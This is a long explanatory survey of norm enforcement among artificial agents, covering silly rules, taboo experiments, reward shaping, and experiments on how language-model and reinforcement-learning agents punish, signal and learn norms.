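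Teo's working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), gives a human benchmark in which final-round contributions rise from 3.0 tokens without punishment to 15.2 with it. It attributes these figures jointly to Fehr and Gächter and to a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Groups in the 2008 study stayed together for ten rounds, so the benchmark does not show how much contributions rise when punishers cannot benefit from punishing.

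The 2008 study also found that some people punish those who contribute a lot, and that this is more common in some societies than others. One explanation is that free riders take revenge on people they suspect of punishing them. Willingness to punish at one's own cost therefore does not guarantee that the punishment supports cooperation.

Galan and Izquierdo mention research from 2004 suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. If so, the satisfaction partly makes up for the tokens the punisher gives up. A program that runs a boat gets no such satisfaction unless its designer includes it in the program's rewards.

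### Harmless rules that make enforcement visible

An agent may also be more willing to comply, or to stay in a group, if it believes the group enforces its rules. Suppose a sixth agent, F, joins the group at the lake. It knows about the breeding-season closure but not whether anyone enforces it. Violations are rare and often hidden, so F may have to wait a year to see how the others respond to one.

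Suppose the group also requires every boat to fly a blue flag on Fridays. The flag has no effect on the fish, but everyone can see whether a boat is flying one. If B scolds C for forgetting its flag, F learns something about the group.

How much F learns depends on how groups differ. Suppose a strict group sanctions 80% of the violations that members see, a lax group sanctions 20%, and F initially considers both types equally likely. After one sanctioned violation, F should be 80% confident that its group is strict, and after three, about 98%. If F sees one closure violation a year and one missing flag a month, the flag rule reduces the time F needs for three observations from three years to three months.

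Hadfield-Menell and co-authors made this argument in 2019, calling such requirements "silly rules" in contrast to important rules such as those on sharing resources. According to the summary in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents in the 2019 simulations could stay in a group or leave for a safer but possibly less valuable life outside it. Groups whose silly rules were a small enough burden were better at keeping members after a shock to beliefs about whether the group could enforce its important rules.

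The argument works only if enforcing the silly rule predicts enforcing the important one. B might readily scold C about a flag, since B loses almost nothing by it, but avoid a dispute with A over illegal fishing. F would then be trusting the group because of scolding that doesn't predict whether the group will enforce the fishing rule.

### The poisonous berries

Köster and colleagues tested whether a silly rule also helps reinforcement learners that start with no knowledge of rules or punishment. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which foraged at a time on a two-dimensional grid. An agent earned 4 points for each berry. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry and reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which colour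 to avoid.

The agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no taboo, the agents had to discover the poisonous berry themselves.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. An agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
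- With two taboos, eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences.

Punishing a marked agent earned 15 points, so the experiment tests how easily agents learn to enforce a norm when they are rewarded for it, not whether they will do so at a loss. The agents still had to learn to recognise a marked agent, approach it and aim, all of which took time away from foraging.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they first became better at punishing marked agents and then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with two taboos initially ate more forbidden berries than agents with one, because twice as many kinds were forbidden, but later they ate fewer. They also spent less time poisoned throughout. The additional taboo, on a harmless berry, gave them more practice at punishing and more experience of being punished.

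The researchers divided training into ten stages and compared the total rewards of populations with one and two taboos. Populations with two taboos earned more in the third and fourth stages. If the second taboo made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance less than once in 300 comparisons. Their advantage in reward did not last to the end of training, but their punishment stayed accurate, whereas some populations with one taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents.

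The advantage tended to be larger when more agents foraged together, when there were more types of berry and when the poison took longer to work, although it did not increase steadily with any of these.

Silly rules have a downside even when they help. Each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, because the target lost 35 and the punisher gained 15. A mistaken punishment lowered it by 55. Once the agents have learned to avoid the poisonous berry, a group that still punishes them for eating the harmless one keeps losing points for training it no longer needs.

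A more serious objection is that the same process could entrench a harmful norm. The environment determined which berries were taboo, and the agents learned to punish anyone with a mark. If the environment had marked agents for eating the most nutritious berry, the same incentives would have taught them to avoid that berry. Even a rule that is harmless for most members may burden some, as a rule that every boat must fly a flag would burden the owner of a boat too small to carry a mast. Members who have learned to sanction every violation would help keep such a rule in place.

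Abolishing every rule that nobody can justify would also be risky. Köster and colleagues describe Latin American groups that add ash when cooking maize. They generally explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, a vitamin that prevents a potentially fatal disease. An outsider could easily have mistaken the practice for a silly rule.

### Signals that coordinate agents

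The mark in the berry experiment showed every agent whom it could profitably punish. A shared signal can also help agents decide which of them should act. To see how, suppose boats A and B approach a narrow channel from opposite ends. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each boat does better by going if the other stops, and by stopping if the other goes. If they cannot coordinate, they can each go at random half the time, which gives them an average payoff of 2.

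A traffic light improves on this by showing green to one boat and red to the other, with each boat getting green half the time. If A sees green, it expects B to stop, so going brings 4 and stopping brings 3. If A sees red, it expects B to go, so stopping brings 1 and going brings 0. Neither boat can gain by ignoring the light, and both now average 2.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent does best by following its signal as long as the others follow theirs.

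The average rises further if the light sometimes shows red to both boats, reaching about 2.67 when it does so a third of the time. A boat that sees red then can't tell whether the other has red or green, and it would gain no more by going than by stopping. But if both boats see red half the time, a boat that sees red will find the other waiting two times out of three. It would then average 2.67 by going and 2.33 by stopping, so it would ignore the signal.

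*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses this kind of game to analyse norms, building on a 2019 theory by Morsky and Akçay. In this theory, a norm both prescribes how an agent should respond to a signal and describes how the other agent will respond. If A believed that B ignored red lights, A would have no good reason to go on green. The description therefore affects whether it is rational for A to adopt the norm, even though A's payoff depends only on what the two boats actually do.

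A duty roster could use the same principle to solve one form of free riding on enforcement. Suppose only B and C can stop A, and either can prevent three trips at a cost of 2. The roster assigns B to even dates and C to odd dates. On an even date, B expects C to do nothing, so B gains 1 by acting and nothing by waiting. On an odd date, B expects C to act, so B gains 3 by waiting and 1 by acting. Both agents therefore do best by following the roster, without needing a metanorm to enforce it.

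If a sanction prevents only one trip, the roster fails because B loses 1 each time it does its duty. The group then has to change the payoffs, for example by paying the agent on duty.

### Whether language-model agents pay to sanction

Large language models learn from texts in which people discuss fairness and punishment, so an agent built on one might sanction others even without a material reason. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested this with a bystander who has 10 points and watches someone divide 30 points with another person. The bystander can spend up to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper concludes that language models prioritize emotion over cost when enforcing fairness.

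Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied groups of seven agents that all ran on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, and then contributed between 0 and 20 tokens to its institution's project. Agents in the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on the others. Each token spent gave another agent either a reward of 1 or a punishment of 3. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

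The researchers compared the models with people in a similar experiment by Gürerk and colleagues from 2006:

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

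All the models in the study preferred rewards to punishments, but people punished more often than they rewarded. A reward passes a token from one agent to another, so two agents that reward each other lose nothing. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target. The models' preference may therefore be sensible, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a net loss to deter a free rider.

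The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a group, the reasoning models contributed less. One explanation generated by o1-mini was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because its institution had no sanctions. The comparison is limited because the models also differ in other ways and two of the five reasoning setups had only one run each. The experiment ran in early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

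Teo tested punishment in 2026 on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models that anyone can download. Groups of four played the public goods game described above. At every size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower when punishment was available. The agents often chose the wrong targets. In three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. The largest model tended to punish low contributors.

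Revenge does not explain this pattern, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it gave out in the next. In two of the three sizes, agents punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had a reason for revenge. Replacing the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect on contributions.

The preprint *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of models and found a similar problem. Its 12 downloadable models included Llama, Mistral and several generations of Qwen. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. Yet contributions in the final round fell in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, in one case by more than half of the agents' tokens. The models that spent most on punishment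 had the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

Punishment helped so little partly because many of these models already contributed heavily without it. Four of them contributed at least 97% of their tokens in the final round without punishment, which left almost no room for improvement. When people play without punishment, their contributions usually decline, so punishment has more room to help.

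All the models in these two studies were small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, so larger commercial models may behave differently. Minor details of the prompt can also change the results. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of two actions in the prompt for a separate game, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

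## Learning norms from approval and disapproval

A sanction improves behaviour only if the target learns from it. A person who gets a cold look in a café can usually work out why, but many agents in simulations receive only a number, which they use to adjust their estimates of which actions bring rewards.

Such agents often use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After every action, it updates the estimate:

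```
new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]
```

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the agent's estimate for the best action there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the agents on the lake disapprove of large catches and rebuke A at the jetty whenever it lands one. A large catch brings A 3 and a modest one brings 1, while a rebuke counts as −5. A already knows that modest catches are worth 1. It has never tried a large one, so its estimates for taking and landing a large catch both start at 0. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its first two trips with a large catch change these estimates as follows:

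```
Trip 1   on the lake:    0 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0)          =  1.5
         at the jetty:   0 + 0.5 × (−5 − 0)                   = −2.5
Trip 2   on the lake:    1.5 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × (−2.5) − 1.5) =  1.125
         at the jetty:   −2.5 + 0.5 × (−5 + 2.5)              = −3.75
```

After the first trip, A has been rebuked but rates large catches at 1.5, above modest ones, because the rebuke has changed only its estimate of arriving at the jetty with too much fish. On the second trip, part of that change carries back to the decision on the lake. A third trip lowers the estimate for a large catch to 0.375, and A returns to modest catches.

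The rebuke takes no fish from A, so it works only because A's designer made the program count it as −5. If it counted as 0, A would overfish forever. In their survey *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) observe that most simulated agents are selfish and adopt a norm either for a higher payoff or to avoid punishment. Whether disapproval changes behaviour in a simulation therefore depends heavily on how much the designers made it count.

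### Warnings as shaping rewards

A needed three rebukes to learn the norm, but a warning from D could have reduced that number. Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards to guide it before the real ones arrive.

Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. An extra reward that had seemed reasonable led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

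Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each situation a potential Φ, a rough measure of how good it is, and adds this reward to each move:

```
F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

An agent that gains extra reward by moving to a better situation loses the same amount when it goes back, so going in a loop gives it no net extra reward. If the final situation has a potential of zero, all the extra rewards in a trip cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which the agent can't influence. The best course of action is therefore the same with and without the extra rewards, a property called policy invariance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potentials are wrong or change during training.

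Suppose D warns A that anyone who lands a large catch gets a rebuke. A gives the situation "at the jetty with a large catch" a potential of −5 and everything else a potential of 0. Heading for the jetty with a large catch now reduces A's immediate reward by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the end of the trip adds 5. Discounted to the start, that 5 is also worth 4.5, so the two cancel. But A learns sooner, because after one trip its estimate for a large catch is 0.5 × (3 − 4.5) = −0.75, and it already prefers modest catches.

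Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner without shaping rewards makes the same updates as one with them if it starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. D's warning thus acts like a prior belief, which experience can correct. If nobody ever rebukes A, large catches remain its best choice, although it will discover this only if it sometimes takes one despite the warning. A policy-invariant warning can help A learn a norm faster when real sanctions support that norm, but it can't replace the sanctions.

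If the potentials depend on actions as well as situations, the guarantee holds only if the agent adds them back to its estimates before it chooses. Otherwise, its choice may change. Behboudian and colleagues also found that a published method for turning any advice into potentials contained a mistake that could make an agent settle on inferior behaviour. Their own method gives advice full weight at first and gradually reduces the weight to zero.

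The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an agent learns quickly. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this fading method and two potential-based ones on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None did better than an ordinary bonus for exploring, which lacks the guarantee.

### A queue that runs on emotions

*Noe* tested social disapproval on 400 simulated agents that queue for food at a grocery shop. The shop serves eight agents per step. Every agent loses one unit of health per step and dies when it has none left, so an agent that waits too long may starve. An agent can jump the queue, but this makes others wait longer.

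In the emotional society, agents that see someone jump the queue respond with a negative emotion, and the culprit feels something like guilt. Proper queueing brings positive or neutral emotions. The program represents these emotions as numbers that fade after two steps, and agents in a bad mood react more strongly. A second society used direct sanctions without emotions. In a third, agents jumped the queue whenever they could not get food, and in a fourth, they always obeyed. These are averages over ten runs:

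| Society | Compliance | Deaths | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |
| Sanctions without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Always obedient | – | 55.3 | 8.95 |

The emotional society established the norm after about 100 steps, compared with about 1,500 in the society with plain sanctions. During this slower learning, agents that learned early to queue died waiting while others still jumped ahead, so the society with plain sanctions lost more members than the one without any sanctions. Its short waits do not indicate success, because more than 40% of the agents that could have been in the queue were dead.

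The paper describes no fines or removals from the queue, so it tests disapproval without force. But the emotional agents also considered the likely consequences of each action, such as starvation, while the agents with plain sanctions relied on past experience of obeying or violating the norm. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of emotions from that of foresight. It also assumes that agents express their emotions honestly and that others read them correctly.

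### Sanctions, tells and hints in a pandemic

The same three researchers extended this work in a system called Nest. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, distinguish three reactions to Becka, who visits a café with symptoms of COVID-19:

- Alice reports her, and Becka has to quarantine. This is a sanction.
- Charlie tells her that people who go out with symptoms have to quarantine. This is a "tell", an explicit message about the norm and its consequences.
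- David is cold towards her. This is a "hint", from which Becka has to infer that he disapproves.

Strictly speaking, all three are sanctions in the broad sense used so far, but the study reserves the word for quarantine.

The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Each agent chooses between staying at home and visiting a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. The norm prohibits agents with visible symptoms from entering these public places. Observers mistake a healthy agent for an ill one 20% of the time and a mildly ill agent for a healthy one 30% of the time. Agents can also learn from reactions to others in the same place.

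The agents use Q-learning with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Death | −2 |
| Forced quarantine | −1 |
| Reaching or missing a goal, such as shopping | +1 or −1 |
| Satisfying or violating the norm (self) | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Satisfying or violating the norm (other) | +0.5 or −0.5 |

Death is only twice as bad as quarantine. In the grocery queue, by contrast, an agent lost 500 by dying and at most 1 through a negative emotion. With a learning rate of 0.001, each experience changes an estimate very little, so the researchers trained the agents for 100,000 steps.

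They compared five societies. To keep the amount of feedback equal, they gave each of the four societies with feedback a 38% chance of some signal:

| Society | Chance of quarantine | Softer signal | Weight of the softer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 0% | None | – |
| Penalty | 38% | None | – |
| Tell | 20% | Tells, 18% | 0.5 as a possible future sanction |
| Emote | 20% | Expressed emotions, 18% | 0.5 immediately |
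| Nest | 20% | Hints, 18% | 0.5 immediately and 0.3 as a possible future sanction |

They then averaged the results over 20 runs of 2,000 steps:

| | Primitive | Penalty | Tell | Emote | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46.3% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 67.1% | 97.5% |
| Dead | 41.0% | 19.8% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 2.1% |
| Vaccinated | 82.4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 32.7% | 93.6% |
| Infected agents at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
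| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Nest had the best result on every measure, and by the end its agents almost never had to quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues conclude that agents establish norms faster when they respond to hints as well as to harder sanctions and explicit messages. They report the same trends with other parameter values.

Of the softer kinds of feedback, only hints, which combined an immediate emotional effect with a forecast of punishment, improved agents' health. Replacing almost half of the quarantines with tells hardly changed health, and replacing them with expressed emotions reduced the share of agents that stayed healthy by ten percentage points.

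Nest differed most from the other societies with feedback in vaccination, which no norm required. The study reports that agents in Nest learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but doesn't explain why agents in the others failed to learn this. One possible reason is that the clinic was among the places closed to agents with symptoms. Observers sometimes mistake healthy agents for ill ones, so agents may have learned to avoid the clinic after being quarantined. This would fit the high vaccination rate in the society without feedback. But the Tell society had the same chance of quarantine as Nest and a vaccination rate of only 35%, so quarantine can't be the whole explanation.

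### What Nest's hints added

A hint in Nest had more weight than a tell. If the two parts of its weight add up, a hint counted for 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of a quarantine, compared with 0.5 for a tell. Hints may therefore have worked better because they were stronger, not because they were subtler. A fairer comparison would give tells an immediate effect too, since people may also feel guilty when told plainly that they did wrong.

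On the same assumption, the average weight of the feedback was 0.38 in the Penalty society and 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.34 in Nest, so heavier feedback doesn't explain Nest's advantage. Nest also had about half the chance of quarantine, and its better results are the strongest evidence in the study for replacing some coercion with disapproval.

The researchers kept quarantine in every society with feedback, so they tested soft feedback backed by coercion, not hints alone. Quarantine was rare in Nest by the end, but that doesn't show that hints would work without it, because a threat can affect behavior even if nobody carries it out. Hints also worked partly by warning of possible quarantine, and that warning would be false if quarantine were removed.

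The agents also shared one set of learned values, which saves data but makes uniform behaviour easier to reach. If 90% of them act alike, that is therefore weaker evidence of a norm spreading than it would be among agents that learn separately. All signals were honest and agents understood them, but real hints are easy to misread. Tzeng and colleagues point out that Becka may wrongly take David's coldness personally.

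Nest's shaping reward raises a further question, because its formula differs from the standard one:

```
F = γ × κ × Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)
```

κ is the probability of a sanction that the agent infers from a signal, which is 0.3 for a hint and 0.5 for a tell. It reduces the first term but not the second, so the two no longer cancel. On the lake, a hint would make A lose 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 on the way to the jetty, but A would still get the full 5 back when the trip ended. That 5 is worth 4.5 when discounted to the start, which leaves a bonus of 3.15 for overfishing.

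This bonus is large enough to change A's best choice. With the real rebuke alone, a large catch is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, compared with 1 for a modest one. With the bonus, a large catch is worth 1.65. The hint would encourage the behaviour it was meant to discourage. Nest therefore keeps the guarantee of standard shaping only if κ is 1.

The agents in Nest did learn to isolate, so the program may not apply the formula this way. The study also describes a simpler rule that gives a hint 30% of the weight of a real sanction. If the program just subtracts this amount, hints discourage violations and nothing cancels them later, so they can change which action is best.

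Without the guarantee, the best behaviour in this simulation may or may not have changed. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other form of extra reward may change the best behaviour unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Forbes and colleagues prove that other forms can preserve it in particular environments. Tzeng and colleagues do not claim policy invariance, and a designer who wants disapproval to have a lasting effect of its own might not want it. But their results can't show that hints only helped agents learn the same behaviour faster, because the hints may also have changed which behaviour earned the most reward.

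### Punishment with a stated norm

People respond differently to a penalty if they know what it is for. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, studied this with 144 students in Valencia, who played the public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, the researchers gave 12 groups each of these options:

- Players could punish one another.
- Players could send a message stating how much one should contribute, with one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences.
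- Players could do both.

Average contributions, out of 20 tokens per round, were:

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups with both options contributed the most, and their members assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in groups with punishment alone. As a result, they earned 31% more than those groups in rounds 11 to 20. Their contributions also stayed higher after the researchers removed both options.

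The advantage over punishment alone is probably smaller than the table suggests. The punishment-only groups contributed about 2 tokens less even before the options differed, although that gap could easily be due to chance. Contributions rose from their starting levels by 4.4 tokens with punishment alone and by 6.2 with both options. The evidence is also modest, with only 12 groups per condition. If the options made no difference, gaps as large as those in rounds 16 to 20 would still arise about 7% of the time.

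Andrighetto and colleagues explain that players learn what to do from the message and take it seriously because of the punishment. When players can only punish, they have to work out the norm by trial and error. The researchers then simulated agents that were driven both to increase their own payoff and to follow the norm. The drive to follow the norm grew stronger when an agent saw others state, obey or enforce it. These agents produced a similar pattern, so such a mechanism could explain the students' behaviour, but the result does not rule out other mechanisms.

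If punishment works partly as a message, the punisher's motives matter too. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that when outsiders were paid to punish, their targets contributed less to others. They argue that a paid punisher sends a weaker signal about the norm because it may only want the money. Groups failed to notice this and offered rewards for severe punishment, which left them worse off. If the lake group paid the agent on duty to enforce the closure, that could weaken the signal to human owners in the same way. Köster and colleagues' berry-picking agents also earned points for punishing, but they learned only from rewards and had no reason to care about a punisher's motives.

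### Explaining a violation

The target of disapproval can also reply. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether a phone should ring. If Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting, for example, the rules "ring for urgent calls" and "ring for family" conflict with "stay silent in meetings". Her agent adds up the expected rewards of the rules on each side, weighted by how reliable each rule has been, and rings if the total for ringing is higher.

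If Alice's phone rings in a meeting and her agent doesn't explain why, a colleague's agent sees only that the phone rang, so it shows disapproval. If Alice's agent explains which rules it followed, the colleague's agent repeats the calculation using the rules it shares, and withholds the sanction if it would also have let the phone ring. If the colleague's agent rejects the explanation and disapproves, Alice's agent lowers its estimates of the rules it relied on. Agents also create new rules by combining successful ones and randomly adding or removing conditions.

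The researchers ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps, with agents that cared about their own payoff, that of others or both. They measured how often people nearby considered an action compliant, which they call cohesion, and the payoffs of everyone affected:

| Society | Cohesion without explanations | Cohesion with explanations | Payoff without | Payoff with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values everyone equally | 55.7% | 88.8% | 1.21 | 1.94 |
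| Selfish | 49.2% | 68.5% | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Considerate | 69.7% | 77.5% | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Mixed | 57.6% | 77.7% | 1.12 | 1.76 |

Agents with a fixed set of rules reached only about 27% cohesion. Explanations helped in every society, but they also changed the norms. Among agents that valued everyone equally and gave no explanations, the norm was to ring for urgent calls, for calls from people they knew, at home and in an emergency room. When these agents gave explanations, the norm was simply to ring.

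Letting a phone always ring, even in a library, is inconsiderate. This behaviour arises in Agrawal and colleagues' simulation partly because of the payoffs it assigns to people nearby. A phone ringing in a library normally gives a neighbour a payoff of −1, but the payoff becomes +1 if the neighbour's agent accepts the explanation for the ringing. Real explanations may make a disturbance easier to forgive, but they seldom make it pleasant. Some of the higher payoffs therefore follow from the assumption that an accepted explanation turns a loss into a gain. However, the payoff benefit persisted when Agrawal and colleagues used payoffs from an earlier study.

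The explanations are also truthful by design, since an agent reports the rules that supported its action. If agents could lie, A could overfish on the lake and claim that it was answering a distress call. The others would have to check the claim, which may take as much work as detecting the violation. Even an honest explanation reveals something about the agent's owner. Agents in an earlier system revealed the whole context of each decision. In a comparison, explaining agents withheld about a fifth of that information and achieved similar results.

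### Feedback without coercion

In the Valencia experiment, at first, groups that could only send messages contributed about as much as groups that could also punish, but after about five rounds their contributions began to fall behind. Messages were enough for players to learn the norm, but not to keep them following it once they saw others ignore it without consequences.

Andrighetto and colleagues acknowledge an opposite result from a 2010 experiment on shared resources by Janssen and colleagues, in which communication produced longer-lasting cooperation without punishment than with it. Participants in that experiment could talk at length and decide whether to adopt a punishment system, while the students in Valencia could only complete a fixed sentence. A longer conversation lets people make promises and agree on a plan, which may explain why the effect of communication lasted longer.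 Other experiments have found that even an unhappy face can affect cooperation.

Rewards are another alternative to force. The language-model agents that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested in 2025 mostly rewarded one another, and some contributed a great deal. But the agents could also punish one another throughout, so these results also do not show what rewards can achieve alone.

Morris-Martin and colleagues list as an open question whether agents would still adopt norms without punishment. For software agents, the answer depends on what they are designed to value. The selfish phone agents, for example, gave no weight to anyone else's reaction, and they learned the same norms whether or not they exchanged explanations.

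This is a serious problem when agents have different owners. The agents in Nest and in the grocery queue all responded to disapproval because the same researchers had designed them. On the lake, A's owner could set the value of a rebuke to 0, and A would go back to large catches. A smaller quota would still leave A with fewer fish, however little weight its program gave to the others' opinion. Disapproval can restrain such an agent if it predicts something the owner cares about, such as B's refusal to lend nets next season, but then the expected refusal is part of what restrains the agent.

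## Inferring the rule behind the sanctions

Agent A learned to avoid large catches because landing one brought a rebuke. Suppose the rebuke came when A landed a large catch of perch at the east jetty on a Sunday. The group may object to large catches, to catching perch, to fishing on Sundays or to A's use of the east jetty. A learner that only adjusts its estimates of reward becomes less likely to repeat what it did in the same situation, without choosing between these rules. That may be enough on this lake, but its estimates may be of little use on a lake with other fish and other jetties.

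Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested ordinary reinforcement learners in a simulated café with a hidden norm, e.g. that everyone must leave by the left door. Each learner had two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Reaching a goal earned 10 points, and violating the norm cost 20. The researchers trained a separate learner for each of 50 norms for a million steps, using Q-learning with a neural network. They then tested it in the café and in places it had not seen, such as a bank or a library. For comparison, they also trained learners without any penalty for violations or collisions. The better of two network designs produced these results:

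| | Goals reached | Both goals reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Café, trained without penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Café, trained with penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| New places, trained without penalties | 34.3% | 4.0% |
| New places, trained with penalties | 11.3% | 2.0% |

Without penalties, the learners reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they often stood still. In the café, they waited on 55% of steps and did nothing but wait in a fifth of the tests. They had apparently learned that moving could bring a penalty, but not which moves the norm prohibited.

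A second cause of the poor results in new places is that the learners had trouble finding their way around, a problem separate from any norm. Even those that had never faced a penalty reached only a third of their goals there.

An agent that identifies the rule can apply it wherever the rule holds. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this kind of ability normative competence. They define it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust future actions accordingly. A detects the rebuke and adjusts, but cannot attribute the rebuke to one feature of its trip.

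### Training on public sanctions

A sanction can influence everyone who sees it or hears about it through gossip. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats this as a key function of sanctions and notes that standard models of reinforcement learning have difficulty explaining it. If A watches B get rebuked, A's reward doesn't change, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives A no reason to revise its estimates.

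Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn from a shared record of sanctions. Each agent can fire a punishing beam at others within range. Whenever an agent has the opportunity, the record shows what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. The agents use the record as follows:

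1. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a picture of the scene and predicts the probability *p* that an agent in that position would fire. The error for each entry in the record is −log(*p*) if the agent fired and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore has an error of 0.11 if the agent fired and 2.30 if it did not. Training reduces the average error.
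2. The agent consults its classifier when it has an opportunity to punish. It receives an extra reward for punishing where the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for punishing where it does not.
3. The agent uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines the food it eats, the punishments it receives and the extra reward from the second step.

In one of the two games that the researchers used, the extra rewards were:

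```
fires, and p is at least 0.5:   +0.2
fires, and p is below 0.5:      −0.4
does not fire:                   0
```

Agents get the extra reward for punishing in line with the group, not for complying with the norm. Their reason to comply is to avoid being punished. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The design avoids free riding on enforcement by giving agents a motive to punish, so it depends on every owner accepting a program with that motive.

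In the first game, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can replant any berry in another colour. The more of the field a colour covers, the faster its berries grow, so a field of one colour produces berries about three times as fast as a field divided equally. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, the other half get 2 points for a green one, and berries of any other colour are worth 1. The agents have to agree on a colour, and each would rather eat than spend time planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can often recognise free riders.

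Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times. In groups with classifiers, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. These groups also earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They punished about as often as ordinary learners did, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished.

The second game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster if agents clean mainly one kind. In ten runs, groups with classifiers managed to concentrate on one kind and earned more as a result. The researchers then changed parts of the design, again with ten runs each:

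- When agents learned only from sanctions they saw themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with the public record.
- When the researchers made the extra reward and the penalty equal, at 0.9 each, earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners.
- When the classifiers kept learning throughout, earnings rose sharply and then fell. In the main experiment, the researchers had stopped the classifiers' training after 50 million steps.

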